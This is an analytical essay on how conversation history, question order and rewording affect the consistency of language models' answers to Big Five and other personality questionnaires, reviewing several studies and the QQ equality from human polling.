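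History made the same model less consistent when the instruction changed. Exact agreement fell from 52.5% to 32.5%, and distance rose from 0.63 to 0.97 points per item. Sandhan and colleagues attribute this to heavy instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions, but they don't test this. Another possibility is that the three instructions led to different opening answers and each run then built on its own, which drove the runs further apart. History would then increase agreement only among runs that start alike. However, with the same three instructions, history raised Llama-3.3-70B's agreement from 13% to 77%, so different openings can't fully explain the results either, unless that model's runs happened to open with similar answers.

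Llama-3.1-8B was the only model whose average exact agreement fell. It dropped from 40% to 24% when the temperature changed, and from 39% to 17% when the instructions changed. Sandhan and colleagues suggest that small models are bad at learning from context. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, also found that history made smaller models less steady. But size doesn't explain the differences among these seven models very well. Llama-3.3-70B gained 27 points on average, and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B gained less than 2.

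Sandhan and colleagues' written summary of the results omits some cases where history made answers less consistent. They write that history consistently helped when the option wording changed, but Llama-3.1-405B's exact agreement fell from 62% to 37% in that condition. They also name Llama-3.1-8B as the only model that history made less consistent when the temperature changed, but Claude 3.5 Haiku got worse on all four measures, slightly on some and clearly on others.

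Claude 3.5 Haiku had the strangest results. With history, its exact agreement rose in four of the five variations, but its trait-profile consistency fell in all five. With paraphrased items, exact agreement rose from 28% to 65% while trait-profile consistency fell from 83 to 66. Perhaps the remaining disagreements were mostly on one or two traits and in the same direction, as in set B. Or history may have made the trait averages more alike within each run, so that dividing by a smaller standard deviation magnified the remaining differences. By this measure, an evaluator who wanted a repeatable profile of Claude 3.5 Haiku would have done better without history.

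Agreement between runs was already high without history, which left little room for improvement. Gemini-1.5-Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B gave identical answers in all three runs, with or without history. With history, exact agreement rose from 84% to 93% for GPT-4-Turbo and from 87% to 92% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These increases are mildly surprising, because one changed answer in a run with history could have changed later answers too.

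### The window experiment

Sandhan and colleagues claim that the model learns how to answer from the earlier question-and-answer pairs, and that this in-context learning is why its runs agree. The claim that history produces in-context learning would be weaker, and almost true by definition, if the term meant any change that examples in the input cause.

Sandhan and colleagues' main evidence is an experiment on one model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. They gave it none, one, three or all of the earlier question-and-answer pairs, starting from the most recent, and plotted its smoothed scores. With more pairs, the curve moved closer to the full-history curve, and they take this as a sign of few-shot learning.

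But as the window grows, the results must converge on the full-history result. With a window of three pairs, the model's input for the first four items is the same as with full history. With a window of 119 pairs, the input is the same for every item. At temperature 0, the same input gives nearly the same answers, so the results would converge whether the model inferred a respondent or only repeated its favourite letter.

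The plot shows nothing between three pairs and all of them, so we can't tell how quickly the results converge. If ten pairs were enough to reproduce the full-history curve, for example, the older answers would hardly matter.

The experiment also doesn't measure steadiness. It compares each window with the full history, not repeated runs with each other, and the figure, according to its caption, illustrates "the mechanism behind the consistency, not the consistency itself". To test whether the mechanism produces consistency, someone would have to do several runs at each window length and check whether exact agreement between them rises with the number of pairs.

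### Changing every earlier answer to neutral

At temperature 0, the models chose option (c), "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", for only two or three of the 120 items. In a second experiment, Sandhan and colleagues changed every earlier answer in the transcript to (c) and counted how often each model chose (c) for the next item.

GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo now chose it for 30 to 35 items, over ten times as often as before. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose it almost every time. Only the earlier answers had changed, so this is good evidence that they influence later ones, much more strongly in some models than in others.

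Sandhan and colleagues go further. They say that Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B answer purely from the history, whereas the GPT models also draw on an intrinsic personality. The experiment can't support that distinction, because a long run of neutral answers is also exactly what a respondent with no opinions would produce. Suppose a model starts out thinking there's a 1% chance that the respondent always picks (c), and that any other respondent picks it 2% of the time. After one planted (c), the probability of the always-neutral respondent is

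$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 0.34$$

and after two it is about 0.96. A perfectly sensible Bayesian would switch to (c) for nearly the whole test, just as Gemini-1.5-Flash did. A model that copied the last letter would do the same, and so would one that was trying not to contradict itself. The GPT models' partial shift is no easier to interpret. They could have a weak tendency to copy, or they could start with a firmer belief that nobody answers (c) to everything.

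Planting (C) makes the problem worse because the neutral option scores 3 on both ordinary and reverse-keyed items, so the usual check for contradictions between them can't be used. Planting (A) on every ordinary item and (E) on every reverse-keyed one would have been more revealing. So would planting mixed answers that fit one character, as Bigelow and colleagues did.

### Profile shifts and question order

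Adding history also changed the personality profiles. Sandhan and colleagues subtracted each model's answer to each item in one presentation from its answer in the other, giving a difference between −4 and 4. They report the differences for four models, of which Gemini-1.5-Flash changed least, followed by Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The two GPT models also had the largest shifts in average trait scores. The paper charts the results without giving the underlying scores, so it's hard to say how large the profile shifts were or whether they made the models look better.

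Sandhan and colleagues propose that the models best at using context shift the most. Their own results with planted answers conflict with this. Gemini-1.5-Flash followed a false history almost completely, so it clearly uses context, yet its own history barely changed its answers. A likelier explanation for the small shift is that its earlier answers resembled those it would have given anyway, so they would change little however strongly history influences the model. The size of a profile shift is therefore a poor guide to how easily a model is influenced.

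The same four models then took the test in three question orders: random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the five traits. The GPT models' profiles stayed about the same, but those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially when the items were grouped by trait. Sandhan and colleagues note that people's personality scores are fairly robust to item order, and conclude that the GPT models are more human-like in this respect.

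Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B were also among the models with perfect agreement in the baseline runs. Their answers repeated exactly while the question order stayed fixed, but their personality changed when the order did. This is weak evidence about the cause, because Kang proved that repeating the previous answer is enough to produce order effects. The experiment also used only three orders, so the GPT models' robustness could partly be luck.

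### Comparison with human ratings of fictional characters

Sandhan and colleagues used role-play to test which of a model's two profiles was more accurate, because there is no correct answer for a model's own personality. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo play 32 fictional characters, from *Harry Potter*, *The Big Bang Theory* and elsewhere, using descriptions and dialogue. The models answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory as each character, and the researchers compared the scores with human annotators' ratings of the same character. They left out traits on which the human ratings were too ambiguous.

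Alignment in the table is the trait-profile consistency between the model's scores and the human scores. Error is the average absolute difference between them. The paper doesn't explain the units of error, but they can't be points on the 1-to-5 scale, because the table includes errors above 4, the largest difference possible on that scale.

| Source of the answers | Alignment | Error | Exact agreement |
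|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.4 | 8.21 | 5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, single-item | 67.9 | 6.94 | 35% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, sequential | 68.7 | 6.45 | 51% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, single-item | 68.6 | 6.67 | 35% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, sequential | 68.9 | 6.42 | 48% |

Conversation history improved both models' results on every measure, and Sandhan and colleagues conclude that it brings role-playing models closer to human judgement. But alignment improved by only half a point on average, and the best result is only 1.5 points above random choice. Either the models played their characters badly or, more likely, the alignment measure barely distinguishes good portrayals from bad ones.

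The error is more informative. Role-play without history cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points compared with random choice, and adding history cut it by a further 0.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.25 for GPT-4-Turbo. That might be a real gain, but the results have no margins of error and cover only 32 characters. Exact agreement rose by 13 to 16 percentage points, so history made the answers much steadier but, at best, slightly more accurate.

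Playing a character also makes earlier answers more likely to help. The character has a known personality, and the model has a description of it from the start, so its early answers are likely to be roughly right and will reinforce the role later. A model that answers as itself has no such description to guide its first answers.

### Steady answers that contradict each other

Sandhan and colleagues introduce testing with history through an illustration in which a model rates "You take charge" as very accurate. Without history, it then gives "You wait for others to lead the way" the same rating. With history, it rates the second statement as very inaccurate. The illustration suggests that reading earlier answers helps a model avoid contradictions, but an appendix to the paper gives little support for this.

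For the appendix, Sandhan and colleagues collected 38 pairs of similar statements, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", and 73 pairs of opposites, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". A model passed on a similar pair if both scores were above 2.5 or both were below it, and on an opposite pair if one score was above 2.5 and the other below. Four models did well on the similar pairs but poorly on the opposites. The researchers accept that in-context learning can make answers steadier without making them logically consistent.

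The scoring oddly counts a neutral answer as a high one, because the cut-off is 2.5 and the middle of the 1-to-5 scale is 3. A model that answers 3 to both "You take charge" and "You try to lead others" passes, and so does one that answers 3 and 5, but one that answers 3 and 2 fails. The models rarely chose the neutral option, which limits the effect. It's also unclear whether the scores are the raw answers. If some items were reverse-keyed, a sensible pair of opposite answers would become two similar scores, and a coherent model would fail.

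If the scores are raw answers, the pattern is just what one would expect from a model that agrees with most things. It would pass nearly every similar pair and fail nearly every opposite one. History isn't needed to produce this tendency. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five test with every item in a fresh conversation. For each trait, they compared a model's average raw answer on ordinary items, $\bar{R}_f$, with its average on reverse-keyed items, $\bar{R}_r$. On a scale with midpoint 3,

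$$\text{trait} = 3 + \frac{\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{bias} = \frac{\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r}{2} - 3$$

A model that averages 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reverse-keyed ones has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both kinds has a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1.

Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with the ordinary items agreed less with the reverse-keyed ones, as they should. Models that agreed more with the ordinary items also agreed more with the reverse-keyed ones, with correlations between .61 and .81. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to bias, compared with 9–16% between people. More capable models had less bias, but still had some. Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 items. Any model that did so on every run would get perfect exact agreement and zero distance, even though its answers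 would reveal nothing about its personality.

If history makes a model more inclined to repeat itself, increased bias could explain why its runs agree more. Separating trait from bias in the answers, with and without history, would show whether that happened.

### Reasoning models and newer systems

Sandhan and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and found that conversation history made it less consistent, the opposite of their main result. The 671B version's exact agreement fell from 64% without history to 14% with it, and its trait-profile consistency fell from 94 to 70. The 8B version also got worse on every measure. They report that the model overanalysed simple questions, and suggest that it sometimes looked for a pattern the user might expect, sometimes tried to match its earlier answers and sometimes followed the majority of those answers.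 They left DeepSeek-R1 out of the main experiments because its reasoning was unreliable.

That decision was questionable because many newer models reason before they reply. The appendix doesn't specify what varied between the runs, so the size of the drop is hard to compare with the other results. Still, history lowered exact agreement here, and the drop is larger than any other effect of history on exact agreement in the paper except a few of the gains.

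No one seems to have repeated the full design on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study, by Kocielnik and colleagues, compared shared and separate conversations for 11 newer models, but it measured whether self-reports match behaviour, not whether runs agree. The effect of a shared conversation still varied widely between models. Self-reported intentions and behaviour correlated at .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku but at −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what it had said. Big Five answers didn't predict behaviour even when they were still in the conversation, and the best correlations on risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty were only .06 to .07. So a model may follow its earlier answers about the task it's about to do, but not its description of itself as conscientious.

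*Stable Personas* (2026) compares a model's self-ratings with observers' ratings during long conversations. A Llama model playing a persona barely changed its self-rating on a questionnaire between turn 6 (25.6) and turn 18 (25.5), but observers' ratings of how strongly it showed the persona fell from 16.6 to 11.8 over the same turns.

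## Larger questionnaire experiments, in which the effect depends on model size

Three runs per condition give only a rough idea of how much a model's answers can vary. Another group gave models personality questionnaires a hundred times or more, and their results only partly agree with those of Sandhan and colleagues. Conversation history made small models' answers vary more. It reduced the variation in large models, but only under some conditions, and the group tested very few large models.

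### An early study with shuffled questions

In *Personality at Scale*, a short 2024 workshop paper, Tosato, Lemay and colleagues gave two personality questionnaires to Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. One was the Big Five Inventory and the other had 100 yes-or-no questions. They ran each model 100 times at temperature 0, shuffling the items each time. They presented the items either one at a time or in batches of 10 or 11, and either kept the earlier answers in the model's context or started each batch afresh.

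When the questionnaire items came in batches, history made the trait scores vary more between runs, which the researchers hadn't expected. When the items came one at a time, small models' scores varied a lot with history, but history made large models' scores steadier. The chart comparing these arrangements covers only Llama 3.1, so "large models" may mean just two, with 70 and 405 billion parameters.

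The reversal is hard to interpret because Tosato and colleagues don't specify the baseline. At temperature 0, an item in a fresh conversation has the same prompt wherever it falls in the shuffled order, so the answer should barely vary, and history can't make it steadier than that. Perhaps the large models were steadier with history than in batches, where shuffling changes which items appear together. Or the prompts may have numbered the statements, so that even a lone item looked slightly different in each run.

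The results for the smallest models are also questionable, because models with fewer than 5 billion weights often gave invalid answers. When Gemma 2B answered "N/A", the researchers replaced it with a "neutral" 2.5, although the middle of a 1-to-5 scale is 3.

### Twenty-three models and a hundred wordings

PERSIST, a much bigger study that Tosato and colleagues published in March 2026, has a clearer baseline. It combines the Big Five Inventory with the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 statements about manipulation, self-importance and callousness, such as "Most people can be manipulated". To compare answers with and without history, the study used 100 wordings of each question, which a language model wrote and two of the researchers checked and improved.

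Each model did 250 runs at temperature 0. For each item, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the answers across runs,

$$SD_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(x_{ir} - \bar{x}_i)^2}$$

where $x_{ir}$ is the answer to item $i$ in run $r$, $\bar{x}_i$ is the average answer and $R$ is the number of runs. An item that gets a 4 in nine runs out of ten and a 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. An even split between 4 and 5 gives 0.5, and an even split between 2 and 4 gives 1. The effect of history is the standard deviation with history minus the standard deviation without it.

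As a group, the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion weights gave more variable answers with conversation history, while the four larger models gave less variable ones. The chart runs from −0.2 to +0.8 points, which suggests that the largest increases were several times the size of the largest decreases. No run in this comparison contained an invalid answer, so malformed replies can't explain the small models' results.

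Across all 23 models, size and the effect of history had a moderate rank correlation of −0.51, with a rough 95% confidence interval from about −0.76 to −0.13. The sample has no models with between 32 and 70 billion weights, so 50 billion is just a convenient place to divide it.

The evidence about large models is limited. Judging by the list of models, the four were Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 235B, from only two developers. Tosato and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for this group, but they count each of the 71 items in each model as a separate observation, 284 in all. Answers from the same model aren't independent, especially when each one can affect the next. If each model counted as one observation, a simple sign test would give a two-sided p-value of only $2 \times 0.5^4 = 0.125$, even with a fall in all four. The finding for small models is firmer because it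 comes from 19 models.

Large models may also look steady because of ceiling effects. Their answers were more favourable than those of small models, often beyond the normal human range, and Tosato and colleagues note that such effects could reduce variability. A model that already gives nearly every flattering item a 5 can only vary downwards. If history pushed large models' answers further towards the ends of the scale, that shift would itself lower their standard deviations. The researchers chart the trait averages with and without history but don't test for this.

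### What reordering alone did

In most of PERSIST's other experiments, the researchers shuffled the questions between runs and kept the earlier answers visible to the model. They point out that shuffling causes variability only if the model can see the conversation history. At temperature 0, therefore, almost all of the variability from shuffling is a carry-over effect.

Scores varied a fair amount, and even models with more than 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3. In an earlier draft, Tosato and colleagues put this figure at 0.4 and reported that reordering shifted personality scores by 20% of the scale on average. The published version replaces the 20% with "large shifts", so the draft's figures are best not used. The comparison of answers with and without history is the same in both versions.

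Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack "the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency". That seems too strong for a standard deviation of 0.3, which could mean that one run in ten differs by a single point. How much this variation matters depends on whether the items vary together. If each of the eight extraversion items varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard deviation of only $0.3/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.11$. If all eight vary together, as they would in a model that infers an outgoing respondent in some runs and a reserved one in others, the average also has a standard deviation of 0.3.

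The researchers wrote a second version of both questionnaires to suit language models, since a model may have no reason to answer an item like "Is depressed, blue" the same way every time. In the new version, this item became "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers were about as variable as before.

For large models, history reduced the effect of rewording but made the order of the questions matter, which it can't do in fresh conversations. With history in view, rewording still caused more variability than reordering in these models. From most to least variable, the four arrangements were therefore:

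- reworded items in fresh conversations
- reworded items in sequence
- reordered items in sequence
- reordered items in fresh conversations, where the answers should hardly vary at all

Evaluators who want a large model's answers to stay consistent when the wording changes slightly might reasonably choose sequential presentation, but those worried about question order should choose single-item presentation.

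### Why the two sets of results can both be right

Where the two studies overlap most closely, they agree. Sandhan and colleagues also reworded the items between runs, and for three Llama models the effect of history on exact agreement followed the same pattern:

| Model | Exact agreement, single-item | Exact agreement, sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 51% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 73% |
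| Llama-3.1-405B | 54% | 63% |

Llama-3.1-8B was also the only one of their seven models with a published size below 50 billion weights. Most of the models in PERSIST were that small. Much of the apparent conflict could come from which models were tested, so an average over either group is weak evidence about models in general.

The studies also varied different things between runs. Sandhan and colleagues changed the temperature, the instructions and the answer options as well as the items, and used only three versions of each. PERSIST's comparison changed only the items but used 100 versions. When the history is kept, two runs can differ by the 44th item in the wording of all 44 statements and in any earlier answers that changed. In fresh conversations, they differ only in the wording of the current statement. Some of the extra variability in small models may therefore come from the wording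 of the earlier questions rather than from the earlier answers.

More variation in the input doesn't have to make the answers less steady, though. Suppose that rewording the current item moves the answer by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that changes in the history independently suggest a shift of the same size. A model that adds the two shifts has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$$

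which is higher than the 0.5 it would have without history. A model that averages them has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.25^2} \approx 0.35$$

and would be steadier still if the history contained many answers whose random shifts cancelled out. Perhaps large models do something closer to averaging and small ones something closer to adding. No one seems to have tested this. One way would be to keep the history fixed while rewording the current item, and then keep the current item fixed while rewording the history.

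The choice of measure matters too. One of Sandhan and colleagues' measures was exact agreement across three runs, whereas Tosato and colleagues used the standard deviation. These can rank the same answers in opposite orders:

| Answers to an item across many runs | Chance that three runs agree | Average distance between two runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in half the runs, 4 in the other half | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
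| 5 in 90% of runs, 1 in the other 10% | 73% | 0.72 | 1.20 |

If history made a model settle on extreme answers that occasionally flipped, exact agreement would rise while the standard deviation more than doubled. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average distance between runs would also rise in this example, and Sandhan and colleagues found that history reduced that distance in most of their comparisons.

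A difference in the prompts could matter even more. According to the appendix to PERSIST, the opening prompt explains that 1 means "Strongly Disagree" and 5 means "Strongly Agree", but the follow-up prompts omit these labels. In sequential presentation, a model on its 40th item has to rely on an explanation from 39 turns earlier. In single-item presentation, every item is the first one, so the prompt should always include the labels. Sandhan and colleagues attached the labelled options to each item.

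A small model that mixed up the ends of the scale might answer 2 in one run and 4 in another without any change in how it described itself. The check for invalid replies wouldn't catch this, because both answers are valid numbers. PERSIST's results for small models could therefore partly reflect how well they handle a long prompt with an incomplete reminder. Repeating the labels on every turn would be an easy way to test this. Until someone does, it's unclear how much of the small models' instability comes from their earlier answers.

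### Reasoning and confidence

PERSIST tested how reasoning affects answers when the history stays in context, but it didn't compare reasoning models with and without history. The researchers shuffled the questions and set the temperature to 0.6. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models gave more variable answers when they reasoned longer. Qwen3, DeepSeek and two Claude models (Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1) gave more variable answers with reasoning than without it. Tosato and colleagues suggest that the models came up with different justifications in different runs, which led to different answers.

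This fits Sandhan and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-R1 became much less consistent when it could see its earlier answers. It doesn't confirm that finding, because PERSIST compared answers with and without reasoning, while Sandhan and colleagues varied whether the model could see the conversation history.

Most of the models also became more confident in their individual answers when they reasoned. Tosato and colleagues measure confidence by perplexity, which for a single answer with probability $p$ is

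$$e^{-\log p} = \frac{1}{p}$$

so that lower perplexity means more confidence. They call it paradoxical that confidence and variability rose together, but there's a simple way for this to happen. Suppose that a model is evenly split between 3 and 4. If it answers directly, each answer has a probability of 0.5 and a perplexity of 2. If it reasons first, it might argue for a 3 in half the runs and for a 4 in the other half, and then give the matching answer with near certainty. Perplexity falls to about 1, but the answers still vary just as much between runs.

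Earlier answers could have the same effect as the reasoning text, since the model builds on the opening answers it gave in that run. The model's high confidence midway through a questionnaire is therefore poor evidence that another run would give the same result.

### The same questionnaire several times in one conversation

*Stable Personas* repeats one questionnaire within a conversation, whereas all of these experiments compare separate runs. Seven models, including GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played adults with strong, moderate or few symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or had no persona. Each model talked about its working day for 18 turns with a neutral listener, played by another model. At turns 6, 12 and 18, it rated itself on an ADHD scale from 0 to 36, and three other models rated it from the conversation so far.

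| Persona | Self-rating at turns 6, 12 and 18 | Observers' rating at turns 6, 12 and 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong symptoms | 28.2, 28.4, 28.4 | 17.5, 15.3, 14.0 |
| Moderate symptoms | 16.8, 17.1, 16.8 | 13.2, 11.7, 10.8 |
| Few symptoms | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| None | 14.9, 15.2, 15.3 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.8 |

The self-ratings hardly changed, while the observers reported fewer and fewer symptoms in the strong and moderate personas. This decline varied by model. For strong personas, it was 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 but only 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

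The models without a persona show that a steady self-rating can be inaccurate. They gave themselves about 15 points throughout, nearly as many as the moderate personas, but the observers found almost no symptoms in the models' responses.

The paper doesn't specify whether the completed questionnaires stayed in the conversation. If they did, the self-ratings could have stayed steady because the model copied its turn-6 answers at turns 12 and 18. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, a follow-up by largely the same team. At turns 3, 6 and 9, they gave the model the questionnaire in a separate copy of the conversation, then continued the original without it. The model never saw its earlier ratings, yet the self-ratings of students with strong symptoms changed by only 0.1 points over a free conversation of nine turns, so these self-ratings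 can stay steady without copying.

However, the models still had access to their persona description. One version stated that the model "often experiences symptoms consistent with ADHD" and listed them. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues argue that the models did more than repeat this text, because they also gave stable answers to items with little obvious connection to it, such as "I avoid new challenges because I lack faith in my abilities". They take this as evidence that the models build and maintain a representation of the personality. But a model that has learned what people with ADHD tend to say could infer its answers from the description each time, without keeping anything from one questionnaire to the next.

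The models without a persona are a better test because they had no description to go back to. Their average in *Stable Personas* looks steady only because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Gemini 3 Pro's self-rating rose from 12.4 to 15.6 between turns 6 and 18, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 16.3 to 13.8. No model with a strong persona changed its average self-rating by more than a point. Some of the movement could be chance, since there were only about twenty conversations per model, but the difference suggests that the written persona was much of the reason the self-ratings stayed steady.

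### Why the observers saw fewer symptoms

The follow-up study suggests a more ordinary explanation for the falling observer ratings than a persona wearing off as the conversation gets longer. In half of its conversations, another model played a friendly listener who could follow the talk wherever it went. The other half used nine fixed prompts about lectures, group work and homework, where attention problems are likely to come up. Observers rated only the latest three turns each time, so their ratings weren't averages over an increasingly long text.

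The observers' ratings of strong personas fell by 4.0 points in free conversation, but by only 0.1 with the fixed prompts. The conversations were equally long, so length alone can't have caused the decline. More likely, the free conversations drifted towards topics that gave the model less reason to mention its symptoms. But Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge that asking repeatedly about situations like those in the fixed prompts can draw out the symptoms mechanically. The fixed prompts show that the model could still express the persona when the subject came up, but not that it would do so unprompted.

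The fixed prompts may also have affected the self-ratings slightly. Students with moderate symptoms rated themselves 1.2 points higher by the end of the scripted conversations, while their ratings fell by 0.3 in the free ones. This could be a carry-over effect, in which a model rates itself as more inattentive because it has just described losing focus in a lecture.

Neither study gave the questionnaire before the conversation began, so both would miss a shift in the first few turns. *SPASM* (2026) has a design that avoids this. The researchers ask a persona three open questions before the conversation starts, such as "What motivates you at this stage of your life?", and ask them again at points along the way. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and measure how far it has moved from the original:

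$$\text{Drift}_t = d_{\cos}\big(\text{emb}(r_t), \text{emb}(r_0)\big)$$

Here $r_0$ is the answer before the conversation, $r_t$ is the answer at time $t$, and $d_{\cos}$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two answers' embeddings. Rephrasing the same answer can also produce some distance, so a fair comparison needs repeated answers from fresh conversations.

A conversation history can change how a model presents itself even when it contains no questionnaire answers. *ContextEcho* (2026) uses a set of five questions at different points in long coding sessions. On its measure of drift, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1's drift was indistinguishable from zero. Haiku is the smaller of the two, which fits the pattern in PERSIST, but across the benchmark's 23 models, neither the developer nor the reasoning tier was enough to predict the amount of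 drift. Some models drifted almost immediately and others only after dozens of steps. The transcripts came largely from other systems, so the results may not apply to a model reading its own.

Long coding sessions often go through compaction, in which a summary replaces the older part of the transcript to save space. This had little effect on the drift. The average change across 169 compactions was −0.03, within the 0.08 margin the researchers had set in advance for calling it no change. The drift therefore doesn't seem to depend on the exact wording of the older replies, which counts against simple repetition as the explanation. But the summaries or the remaining recent turns may have preserved enough of the original style to keep the drift going.

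## Experiments on the order and the number of questions

Swapping the order of two questions is a simple way to test for carry-over effects, because it changes only their position. Pollsters did this with people long before anyone tried it with language models, and the human results provide a standard for judging the models' behavior.

### The Clinton–Gore poll

In a 1997 poll, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans about the honesty of Bill Clinton and Al Gore, half of them about Clinton first and half about Gore first. Clinton's honesty rating was 50% when his question came first and 57% when it came second, while Gore's was 68% when his came first and 60% when it came second.

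In the repetition model, a share $r$ of respondents repeat their first answer and the rest answer afresh, so each man's rating gives an estimate of $r$:

$$r_{\text{Gore}} = \frac{68 - 60}{68 - 50} \approx 0.44 \qquad\qquad r_{\text{Clinton}} = \frac{57 - 50}{68 - 50} \approx 0.39$$

The two estimates are close, but the headline percentages include people who gave no clear answer. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give the results for respondents who answered yes or no:

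| | Yes to both | Clinton only | Gore only | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton first | 49.0% | 4.5% | 17.7% | 28.9% |
| Gore first | 56.3% | 2.6% | 19.9% | 21.3% |

With these figures, Gore's rating implies an $r$ of about 0.42 and Clinton's only 0.23. The share of people who gave two different answers provides a third estimate. In the repetition model, the answers can differ only if the respondent answers the second question afresh, so

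$$P(\text{answers differ}) = (1-r)\big[p_A(1-p_B) + (1-p_A)p_B\big]$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the rates of saying yes when each question comes first. The part in square brackets is 48% for this poll, but only about 22% of respondents gave different answers, which implies an $r$ of about 0.54. A single repetition rate can't be 0.23, 0.42 and 0.54 at once. The likely reason is that many people who trusted Clinton would have trusted Gore anyway, so their answers matched without any copying.

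This problem doesn't arise with a single language model. If the model answers the two questions in separate conversations with fixed prompts, its answers are independent, so if they match more often in a shared conversation, the increase is a carry-over effect.

The repetition model also does badly on other polls. As Kang notes, order effects across human surveys barely track the gap between the two fresh rates, and some polls move in directions that repetition can't produce. Repetition can only pull the lower rate up and the higher rate down. But when Gallup asked about Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole in 1995, the rate for Gingrich, who was less trusted, fell by 7 points when he was asked about second, and Dole's rose by 3, which is contrast instead of assimilation. In a 1996 poll on hostility between black and white Americans, both rates rose by 10 points or more when their question came second.

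### The QQ equality

These polls have something in common despite their different order effects. In the Clinton–Gore poll, 22.1% of respondents gave different answers to the two questions when Clinton came first, and 22.5% did when Gore came first. Wang and Busemeyer call this regularity the QQ equality, short for "quantum question": the two answers disagree equally often in either order. To test it, researchers calculate

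$$q = \big[p_{AB}(\text{yes, no}) + p_{AB}(\text{no, yes})\big] - \big[p_{BA}(\text{yes, no}) + p_{BA}(\text{no, yes})\big]$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the probability of a pair of answers when question A comes first, $p_{BA}$ is the probability when B comes first, and the answers appear in the order of the questions. The equality holds if $q = 0$. In the Clinton–Gore and Gingrich–Dole polls, $q$ was −0.003. Kang reports that later work found the equality to hold closely across 72 data sets, most of them from national surveys.

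The equality comes from the mathematics of quantum theory but doesn't require quantum processes in the brain. Wang and Busemeyer represent a person's belief as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The closer the arrow is to a direction, the more likely that answer, and giving the answer turns the arrow to point that way. In their simplest example, a respondent has a 70% chance of trusting Clinton if asked about him first, and a 96% chance of trusting Gore if asked about him first. The chance of trusting whichever man comes second is 50%. In the theory, the probability of moving from one direction to another is the same both ways, which implies the equality.

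It also depends on the first answer being the only thing that changes the context. A 1999 poll about two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, did not meet this condition because Gallup introduced each question with background on the charges against the player. Respondents answered the two questions differently 34% of the time in one order and 19% in the other.

Kang proved that plain repetition satisfies the equality too. The formula for how often the answers differ stays the same if $A$ and $B$ change places, so a model that just copies some of its first answers gets $q = 0$. The equality fails if the model repeats one answer more readily than the other:

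| How the second answer arises | Do the average answers depend on order? | $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian inference about the respondent, with sampled answers | No | 0 |
| Repetition, equally often after yes and no | Yes, if $p_A$ and $p_B$ differ | 0 |
| Repetition, at rate $r_y$ after yes and $r_n$ after no | Usually | $(r_n - r_y)(p_A - p_B)$ |

Suppose that a model copies its previous answer 60% of the time after a yes and 20% of the time after a no, and otherwise answers as it would in a new conversation. In a new conversation, it says yes to question A 50% of the time and to question B 70% of the time. Its two answers then differ 34% of the time when A comes first and 26% of the time when B does, so $q = 0.08$. A model could plausibly copy a yes more often than a no, since Ahmad and colleagues' judge model was easier to push towards Yes than towards No.

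The first row of the table has no order effect because, in ordinary probability theory, "yes to both" is the same event whichever question comes first. An order effect in sampled answers is therefore evidence that the model is not doing exact inference about a respondent, unless the order itself is informative. But a $q$ of zero is only weak evidence for any one explanation.

### Near-certain answers in a small model

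Kang applied the test to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, using 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old surveys, three were versions of these with the names changed, and five were new.

For each pair, he first measured the probability of each answer to the opening question. He then planted each of those answers in the history in turn and measured the probability of each answer to the second question. Suppose the model answers yes to the first question with probability 0.9, and yes to the second with probability 0.8 after a yes and 0.3 after a no. Its overall probability of answering yes to the second is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75$. This method gives exact probabilities without thousands of sampled runs, and it covers histories that the model would rarely produce itself.

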